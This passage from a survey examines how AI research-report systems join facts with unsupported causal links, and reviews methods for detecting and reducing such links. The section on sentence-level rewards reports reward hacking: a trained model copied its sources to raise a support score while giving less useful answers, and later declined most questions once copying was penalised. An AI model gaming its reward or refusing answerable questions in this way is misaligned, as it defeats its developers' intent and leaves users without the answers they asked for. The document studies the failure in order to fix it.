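One example is the claim that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit the repair of damaged DNA. The study it is based on found this effect for the spike protein of the virus, so the claim depends on the premise that the spike protein from the vaccine behaves in the same way. Writing this premise down makes it clear what evidence is missing.

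A claim can need several such premises. A study cited for the claim "Hydroxychloroquine is a cure for COVID-19" found that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus. The researchers used cell cultures and tested the drug on SARS-CoV-1 rather than the virus that causes COVID-19. The claim therefore depends on the result also holding in people and for the second virus. A checker who read only the sentence about reduced infection would miss both problems.

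Glockner and colleagues based their collection on articles by Health Feedback, an organisation that reviews health claims with the help of scientists. The collection contains 184 false claims, each with one to five gaps in its reasoning, for a total of 435 gaps. For each gap, a language model received the claim, the accurate premise and a paraphrase of the passage that exposes the problem. The model had to write the fallacious premise and choose the type of fallacy from a list of nine.

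The researchers then judged a sample of 240 answers by hand. With its better prompt, GPT-4 wrote a premise that fitted the gap in about 87% of cases, but also named the right fallacy in only about 50%. Meta's Llama 2 70B wrote a fitting premise in no more than 23%. The premise matters much more than the fallacy's name when checking links, because the checker can use it to decide what to look for in the sources.

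The researchers' best automatic measure of premise quality had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human judgements, so a developer who wants to know whether a model writes good warrants still needs people to read them.

These results also come from an easier task than checking a report. Every claim in the collection is false, and the model already has the passage that shows why. The tests do not measure whether a model would accept a sound link or invent a bad premise for it. Each claim relies on a single publication, so the collection has no links between facts from different sources.

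*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) removes some of this help by adding passages from the publications themselves to the collection and requiring models to find the relevant passage before identifying the fallacy. In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) trained models on artificial examples of fallacies and raised the F1 score of the small Llama 3.1 8B by more than 35 percentage points. However, they tested only whether the model could name the fallacy when given the fallacious premise.

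People miss gaps too. Three annotators worked through 70 of the claims separately, and the researchers merged their findings into one list. On average, each annotator had found 72.5% of the gaps on it, even though all three had Health Feedback's explanation of what was wrong with the claim. If annotators missed gaps independently of each other, two of them would together find

1 − (1 − 0.725)² ≈ 92%

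The true figure is probably lower, since both are likely to miss a subtle gap. The merged list also leaves out any gap that all three missed.

### Finding the source to check

The fourth step is difficult when a sentence has no citation, and sentences that state a link often have none. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to recover the missing citation from earlier in the report. In their example, a sentence with a citation says that a type of solar cell has achieved efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. The next sentence makes a causal claim without a citation: "this dramatic increase is due to the layering of different semiconductor materials".

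For each sentence s, a language model identifies the set R(s) of earlier sentences that s depends on. If C(s) is the set of citations attached to s itself, the sources to check are

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …, for every sentence r₁, r₂, … in R(s)

The sentence about layered materials therefore inherits the citation for the laboratory efficiencies. The same model then checks whether that source supports the causal claim. Han and colleagues require a source to clearly and directly contain the core of a claim, including any causal relation, so the claim fails if the source gives the efficiency without the reason for it.

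Only 62.5% of the claims that needed checking in the reports had their own citation. The system could check about 91% when it also used inherited citations. In a test on 131 claims, about 71% of the citations it recovered were correct. Taking all the citations from a wide range of nearby sentences found up to 93% of the correct ones, but also brought in many more irrelevant sources.

The system can still miss an unsupported link in two ways. It splits sentences into separate claims before checking them, which may remove the connection. It also sets aside claims for which it finds no source and claims it classifies as needing none, such as common knowledge and statements derived from the report's own content. "The bridge therefore caused the decline" could be set aside this way. The system's decisions about which claims to check had an F1 score of 79%, which means many were wrong.

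Han and colleagues also tested how well the model detects unsupported claims. Two people had checked 100 claims by hand, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.80), but found only five that the sources did not support. The researchers therefore created more unsupported claims by negating supported ones or changing their numbers. The version of the model they chose correctly classified 88.5% of the altered claims and 77.0% of the original ones. None of the alterations added a false connection between true facts, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would catch one.

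### Deciding whether the sources establish the link

The fifth step requires a checker to combine sources without filling in what they leave out. *CompareDR* uses an AI checker that must not infer missing premises. The checker receives a claim, a narrow question and passages from the sources. If a source covers only one component of the claim, the checker must call the support "partial". It also gives separate verdicts on whether the cited pages support the claim and whether the evidence as a whole does.

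In one case, the checker found the same kind of fact-to-topic link as in the Lahaina sentence. A report by Google's Gemini Deep Research described how a spinning cone column, a machine with moving parts, removes alcohol from wine, but the study it cited was about GoLo, a different technology with no moving parts that operates under different conditions. The AI judge lowered the report's score for evidence from 4 to 3 out of 5.

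The overall benefit was less clear. The judge agreed with the human reviewer on 69 of the 80 pairs whether or not it received the checker's findings. Its agreement was lowest on the quality of evidence, at 58.75%. The checker also made mistakes, such as treating a page it could not open as a reason for a lower score. One person supplied all the human preferences. No experiment tested the effect of removing the rule about missing premises.

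*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each fact in a text is true, instead of giving a single verdict. The system splits the text into atomic facts and retrieves sources for them. A language model then estimates whether each source entails or contradicts each fact, and how confident it is in that judgment. The system starts by giving each fact a 50% probability of being true and each source a 99% probability, then uses all the relations to update the probability of each fact.

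In one of their examples, one source entails a fact with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. Allowing for the 1% chance that a source is wrong, the two sources contribute these weights:

| | If the fact is true | If the fact is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source that entails it | 0.800 | 0.206 |
| Source that contradicts it | 0.108 | 0.900 |

The probability that the fact is true is then

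(0.800 × 0.108) / (0.800 × 0.108 + 0.206 × 0.900) ≈ 0.32

If a third source contradicts the one that counted against the fact, the probability rises to 0.59. The method can therefore handle conflicts between sources, which FActScore assumes do not occur.

On ChatGPT's biographies from the FActScore study, the system had an F1 score of 0.83 with either of the two larger models, compared with 0.73 and 0.74 for FActScore. The improvement came from comparing each fact with all the retrieved sources, not just those retrieved for it. Adding the relations between sources made no difference to this score because most of the sources agreed.

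Because the system does not model relations between the text's own statements, it would not represent the word "so" in the Estby paragraph. It could still check a link if the splitter kept it as a separate fact. "The bridge caused the population to fall" should stay at 50%, because no source entails or contradicts it. "The ferry stopped three years before the bridge opened" is supported, but it should also stay at 50%, because the system compares a fact with one source at a time and neither source gives both dates.

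### Testing a checker with reversed causes

Developers can test a checker by giving it links that they know to be wrong. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) builds such tests from government reports, meeting transcripts, medical papers and stories. GPT-4o summarises a document, writes a claim that the document supports, and creates faulty versions of the claim. One type of fault, called a discourse error, reverses cause and effect, swaps a claim with its evidence, or presents a reason for something as a reason against it.

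GPT-4o then checked the claims against the documents. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across four document collections and two limits on document length.

| Type of claim | GPT-4o's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Supported by the document | 0.88–1.00 |
| Contains an added detail that the document does not support | 0.80–1.00 |
| Negated | 0.96–1.00 |
| Contains a wrong name or relation | 0.76–0.96 |
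| Contains a discourse error | 0.72–0.86 |

A claim that reverses cause and effect uses the same names and events as the original, which may be why it is harder to detect than an added "not". Human annotators confirmed the labels of about 99% of the contradictory claims they checked, which included discourse errors, though some of the failures could still come from badly made test claims. The weakness may also be smaller than it appears in the table, because GPT-4o had an overall F1 score of 0.97 on a separate test in which a fifth of the claims had discourse errors.

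Most unsupported links differ from these errors because no source contradicts them. Some of the project's other artificial claims are more like unsupported links. GPT-4o kept the people and things in a supported claim but added a relationship between them that the document does not establish. Elaraby and Maheswari used these claims to train checkers but left them out of their own test set. Testing current models on such claims would be useful, preferably with facts from two documents instead of one.

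Training on artificial claims raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the project's test set from 0.77 to 0.82 at best, but Qwen 2.5 7B, which started at 0.86, got worse with every type of training claim. A developer should therefore test a trained checker against the original model before replacing the original.

### What to automate, and what the check costs

Software can take over much of the preparation, but a person should still make most of the final decisions.

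| Step | What software can do | What a person should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark the links | List explicit links such as "because" and "therefore" | Look for links implied by order |
| Write out the argument and its warrant | Draft both | Check that the warrant fits and is not stronger than necessary |
| Find a source | Trace citations and retrieve likely passages | Read the surrounding text when an important conclusion depends on the link |
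| Decide whether the sources establish the link | Confirm dates, numbers and direct statements | Judge causes, and links that depend on several sources |
| Choose the label | Suggest one | Decide what is relevant and whether the wording is cautious enough |

The division of work between person and model could change quickly. GPT-4o and Llama 2 are far behind the models of late 2026, which probably write better warrants and miss fewer reversed causes. But none of these projects measured how often a checker finds unsupported links that arose naturally in a report, so there is no error rate to justify leaving a person out.

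None of these studies timed a manual check of links. *CompareDR* does not record how long its annotation took. The closest figure comes from Han and colleagues, whose experts took an average of 1.5 hours to rate the overall quality of one report. Checking every link would probably take longer, because the expert would have to open the sources and write out the warrant for each link. At three minutes per link, a report with 100 links would take five hours to check.

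The automatic evaluation by Han and colleagues cost about $0.50 to $1 per report, so software can reasonably check the individual facts first. Someone with only an hour could then check about 20 links, at about three minutes each, ideally the ones that the report's main conclusions depend on.

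## How unsupported links can be reduced

Checking links by hand is slow, so developers have good reason to prevent bad links instead of searching for them afterwards. They can change what the writing model reads, how the system stores inferences and plans a report, how they train the model, or how it revises a draft. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but nearly always on citations in general rather than on links between facts.

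### Giving the writer extracts from single documents

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q, whose orchestrator normally writes the final report from research notes. These notes merge several documents and are prone to errors. In the first change, they replaced the notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited, and each extract came from a single document. In the second, they kept the notes and added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

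They tested each change separately on all 50 English queries in DeepResearch Bench. The numbers after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much an average might vary with a different set of queries.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Report quality (RACE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
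| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Recall rose by about five points in both cases, with no clear change in report quality. The gains are uncertain, though. If we treat the original and the version with extracts as independent samples, the standard error of the difference in recall is

√(3.9² + 4.1²) ≈ 5.7 points

This is larger than the gain of 5.2 points. The evidence for better precision is somewhat stronger, with a gain of 6.5 points and a standard error of about 3.6. All three versions answered the same queries, so comparing them query by query could be more conclusive, but the published table gives only averages.

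Even if the gain in recall were certain, it would not show that links had improved, because recall also rises when a model adds a missing citation to a sentence that was already sound. The test also leaves out many of the transitions and inferences where bad links occur.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors that remained after they added the instruction. The orchestrator's share of errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%. Citation errors fell from 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's errors, and hallucinations rose from 30% to 40%. Combining these shares with the recall figures gives about nine orchestrator hallucinations per 100 sentences both before and after the change. This estimate is rough because the original shares came from only 20 queries, but it suggests that the instruction mostly improved the citations and did little to reduce unsupported content.

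A model can also follow the instruction and still write that the museum dropped its fee and attendance "therefore" rose, since both facts have citations. Hirsch and colleagues did not test an instruction aimed at links, which would have to prohibit connecting two facts unless the sources establish the connection or the text marks it as an inference.

Replacing the notes should at least remove bad links that an earlier agent wrote into them, such as the claim that an engine test had confirmed a data-sharing policy. But the orchestrator still has to connect the extracts itself and can make new mistakes.

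Extracts also make it easier to track where information came from. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes programs that shorten documents by selecting passages from those that rewrite them. Selected passages can keep their source identifiers, but the rewritten units in that study have none. If a rewritten summary joins two facts, the model that reads it has no record of whether the connection came from a source.

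### Storing an inference with its grounds

A system can save an inference as a separate record, with the facts for and against it. *ScholarStack* (2026), by the ScholarSeed AI Team at Alibaba, describes a system that does this for scientific papers. The system has three layers: facts from individual papers, categories and relations that organise those facts, and interpretations that draw on several papers.

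Each interpretation has an account (its conclusion), a scope (the topic, conditions and studies it covers) and a basis (the stored facts cited for it). The system marks each cited fact as supporting, opposing or limiting. The table shows how the museum example might look in this form, with an exhibition from a third, invented source.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Account | Free entry may have contributed to the rise in attendance. |
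| Scope | One museum in 2019 and 2020, as covered by three news stories |
| Supporting facts | The museum dropped its fee in 2019. Attendance rose by 30% the following year. |
| Opposing facts | None found |
| Limiting fact | A popular exhibition opened in 2020. |

A model that receives only the two supporting facts can easily join them with "therefore". If it receives the full record, it also has the exhibition and the more cautious wording.

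Software rejects any interpretation that cites a fact missing from the store. This confirms only that the cited facts are in the store, so a separate review is needed to determine whether they support the conclusion. A new interpretation does not count as verified just because its facts are verified. If a source changes, everything that depends on it must be checked again.

The ScholarSeed team tested the system on 797 questions that each required at least two papers, and had an AI judge score the answers out of 20. The system averaged 17.01 with only the first two layers and 18.41 with the stored interpretations added. Its score for integrating and comparing papers rose from 2.80 to 3.48 out of 4. The judge compared the answers with a fixed set of evidence, so the higher scores are some evidence of better synthesis, but the team did not count unsupported links.

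A second test had the system write the related-work sections of 64 papers. A judge then compared each claim with the original references.

| Result of the check | Model reads the full papers | Model reads ScholarStack's records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 91.82% | 92.43% |
| Wrong citation | 2.14% | 1.10% |
| False | 1.81% | 1.15% |
| Unverifiable | 4.23% | 5.31% |

The rise in unverifiable claims matters here because unsupported links rarely contradict their sources, so the fall in false claims is not good evidence that links improved. The extra unverifiable claims may have had nothing to do with links, however. Building the records also takes work. It used about 25 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in a separate experiment with 500 papers, which is worthwhile only if the system reuses the records.

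*AskChem* (Yan, Martiniani and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 2.4 million claims from 147,000 chemistry papers. Each claim has a verbatim quotation and the paper's DOI. The database also stores about 171,000 relations between claims, such as "supports", "contradicts", "extends" and "derives from". A writing model can therefore look up whether one finding supports another instead of guessing from similar wording.

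This project did check links directly. One of its authors, a chemist, examined a sample of 148 relations that the software had stored and reached a decision on 146. Of those 146, 143 (97.9%) were of the correct type. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer on the project. It also doesn't show how many real relations the software missed, or whether a model writing from the database would add unsupported ones.

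When GPT-5.5 answered 30 chemistry questions using the database, every DOI it gave was real, compared with 88.3% without retrieval. The share of cited papers that were on topic rose from 65.8% to 86.6%, but the score for numerical detail tied to a citation fell from 8.1 to 5.9. Yan and colleagues warn that a quotation and a DOI make a claim traceable but don't prove that the claim is a correct interpretation of its source. The Lahaina sentence, for example, had a traceable citation.

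### A traceable chain from source to claim

*From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes recording the reasoning as well as the sources. The system would link each claim to specific passages through one or more reasoning steps, and label each step as deduction, induction or synthesis. In the museum example, the claim would link to a step that infers a cause, and that step would link to the two news stories. A reviewer could then question the inference without guessing how the model reached it.

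The proposal includes four measures:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete chain back to their sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations whose source entails the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

The first two measures, coverage and soundness, don't fit links very well as defined. A bad inference can have a complete chain, so it can get the highest coverage score. Soundness compares a claim with one source at a time, so a correct interval between two dates would fail if the dates came from different sources. To evaluate links, a developer would also need to test whether all the sources behind a reasoning step together support its conclusion.

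The proposal's example compares a system that records its reasoning with one that doesn't. The first scores 1.0 on coverage, soundness and contradiction transparency, while the second scores 0.33, 0.25 and 0. These scores illustrate the formulas and don't come from an experiment.

### Planning each section from its evidence

A system can also reduce the number of unrelated facts a model sees while it writes. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba system that attaches evidence to the outline before writing begins.

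A planning agent alternates between searching and revising the outline, and lists the stored evidence for each section. A writing agent then retrieves only the evidence listed for the section it is working on, and removes that evidence from its prompt when the section is finished. Unlike STORM's writer, it can still read the earlier sections.

On DeepResearch Bench, the planner saved about 112 pages per report, which can be paired in about 6,200 ways. If a section uses ten of those pages, the writer can form only 45 pairs. This should leave fewer opportunities for digressions, but it could also cause the writer to miss a limitation that the planner assigned to another section.

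Li and colleagues compared this method with a writer that received all the stored evidence at every step.

| Measure | All the evidence | Evidence for the current section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation accuracy | 86.73% | 93.37% |
| Insight | 42.72 | 50.02 |
| Readability | 43.82 | 49.79 |

Restricting the evidence did not lower the judge's rating of the reports' insight. But neither the insight score nor citation accuracy measures links separately, so the insight score of 50.02 could partly reflect connections that no source supports.

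The method also depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the 93.37% citation accuracy in the table, while a small Qwen model in the same system reached only 25%. Li and colleagues then trained the small model on about 3,300 examples of planning and 3,100 of writing, produced by a stronger model in the same system. Its citation accuracy rose to 85.9%, and its overall report quality scores on two other benchmarks also improved. It had learned to retrieve evidence and cite it correctly, which is necessary for sound links but does not guarantee them.

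### Labelling inferences in the text

Readers could check links faster if the text showed which sentences were inferences. Otherwise a model's interpretation can look like a report of what the source contains. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes models that presented attributed opinions as facts, including a senator's view of the dangers of TikTok. The models also named intended audiences that the documents didn't indicate.

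*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) recommends that researchers who use AI keep separate records of what a text contains, what the model produced and how the researcher interprets it. For example, a model might find that two words often occur together, but a researcher would need further evidence before presenting this as a historical cause. The essay makes a conceptual argument and does not measure whether separate records reduce errors.

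*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to add such labels as it writes. After each sentence, the model lists the source sentences it used and marks each one as a quotation, a compression (a summary or paraphrase) or an inference. The training examples came from GPT-4o, and human experts checked and corrected them.

GenProve, a trained model based on the small Qwen3-8B, had an F1 score of 51.21 out of 100 for naming both the right source sentence and the right relation. The best of the 14 other models scored 44.55. Those models had only written instructions, so some of the difference may come from GenProve's training on this labelling scheme. All the models labelled inferences much less accurately than quotations.

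Wei and colleagues used two rewards in training, one for correct labels and one for similarity to a reference answer. When they removed the reward for similarity, the labelling score rose to 60.32, but an AI judge's overall rating fell from 3.14 to 2.71 out of 5. When they instead removed the reward for labels, the labelling score fell to 24.67 and the rating to 2.20.

The labels also have no category for an inference that goes beyond the sources. In this scheme, an inference is a conclusion that the sources logically support, and the experts revised or discarded examples that did not meet this definition. If the model drew an unsupported conclusion and labeled it an inference, the label could make the sentence look more trustworthy. A scheme for labeling links would need to separate conclusions that the sources establish from those they only suggest. Even the existing labels could help a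 reader with limited time decide what to check first, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

### Rewarding supported sentences

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the types of answer that earn high rewards more likely. An obvious way to reduce unsupported text is to reward the model for the share of its sentences that the sources support. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach can fail badly.

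Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, mostly because the model had learned to copy. The share of its words taken directly from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. A measure of how often the answers contained the expected information fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

Copied sentences contain only the connections already in the source, so a model that copied everything would probably produce few unsupported links, but it would do little of the synthesis people want from a report. Penalising copying did not solve this problem, because the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

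Pham and colleagues propose giving credit to individual sentences instead of whole answers. For a sentence s, the credit is

r(s) = a(s) × n(s) × f(s)

- a(s) is 1 if the model wrote the sentence itself and 0 if it copied it.
- n(s) is 1 if the sentence adds something to the question and 0 if it does not.
- f(s) is a number from 0 to 1 that rises with a checker's confidence that the passages support the sentence. It is 0 if the confidence is too low.

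A copied, empty or unsupported sentence receives no reward. Training compares each sentence with all the others in a group of eight answers, so a poor sentence cannot benefit from a good one beside it.

The researchers tested four models on five datasets. At the median, the error rate among sentences that the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. AI judges rated the complete answers about as highly as those of the original models.

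This is the most promising training result for reducing unsupported links, because it improves the sentences in which a model makes its own connections. But the checker judges one sentence at a time, so it misses links implied by sentence order. Pham and colleagues also did not score links separately. If the checker tends to accept an unsupported "therefore" because it sounds plausible, training will reward the model for writing it.

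A developer could adapt the reward so that it rewards an inference only if the sources establish it or the text marks it as uncertain. Rewarding only the share of links that are supported would be risky, since a model could raise its score by making only trivial links, such as stating the number of years between two dates.

Training a system to write full research reports usually combines several rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) rewards a report for meeting criteria that the researchers derived from evidence, with smaller rewards for citation quality, format and sufficient searching. This gives the system some incentive to cite well, but a stronger one to include the content the criteria require.

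In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), training a 30-billion-parameter model with a reward that takes citations into account raised its quality score on DeepResearch Bench from 37.51 to 41.99 and its insight score from 28.85 to 35.87. These scores reflect the judge's opinion of the reports and don't measure whether the reports' sources supported the additional insights.

### Repairing a finished draft

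The last chance to remove a bad link is after the system has written the report, but simply asking the system to revise its work is risky. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five deep research agents in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. The agents made more than 90% of the changes that simulated users requested, but also damaged 16% to 28% of the content they had previously covered.

The share of cited claims that their sources supported also fell. The table shows the size of the drop across three sets of questions. It omits the fifth agent, whose developers did not train it to cite sources.

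| Agent | Asked to reflect and revise | Asked to add or correct content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 2.4–10.3 points | 10.3–16.9 points |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 55.6–67.4 points | 8.5–26.7 points |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 3.3–8.5 points | 5.2–9.1 points |
| DR Tulu | 2.6–5.7 points | 4.0–5.8 points |

More detailed instructions and a separate agent for revisions did not solve the problem. None of the requests was to remove an unsupported link, so the figures do not show how well agents would do that. They suggest that an agent could fix the link but introduce new errors elsewhere.

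A safer approach is to change only the faulty sentence and use software to confirm that the rest of the text is unchanged.
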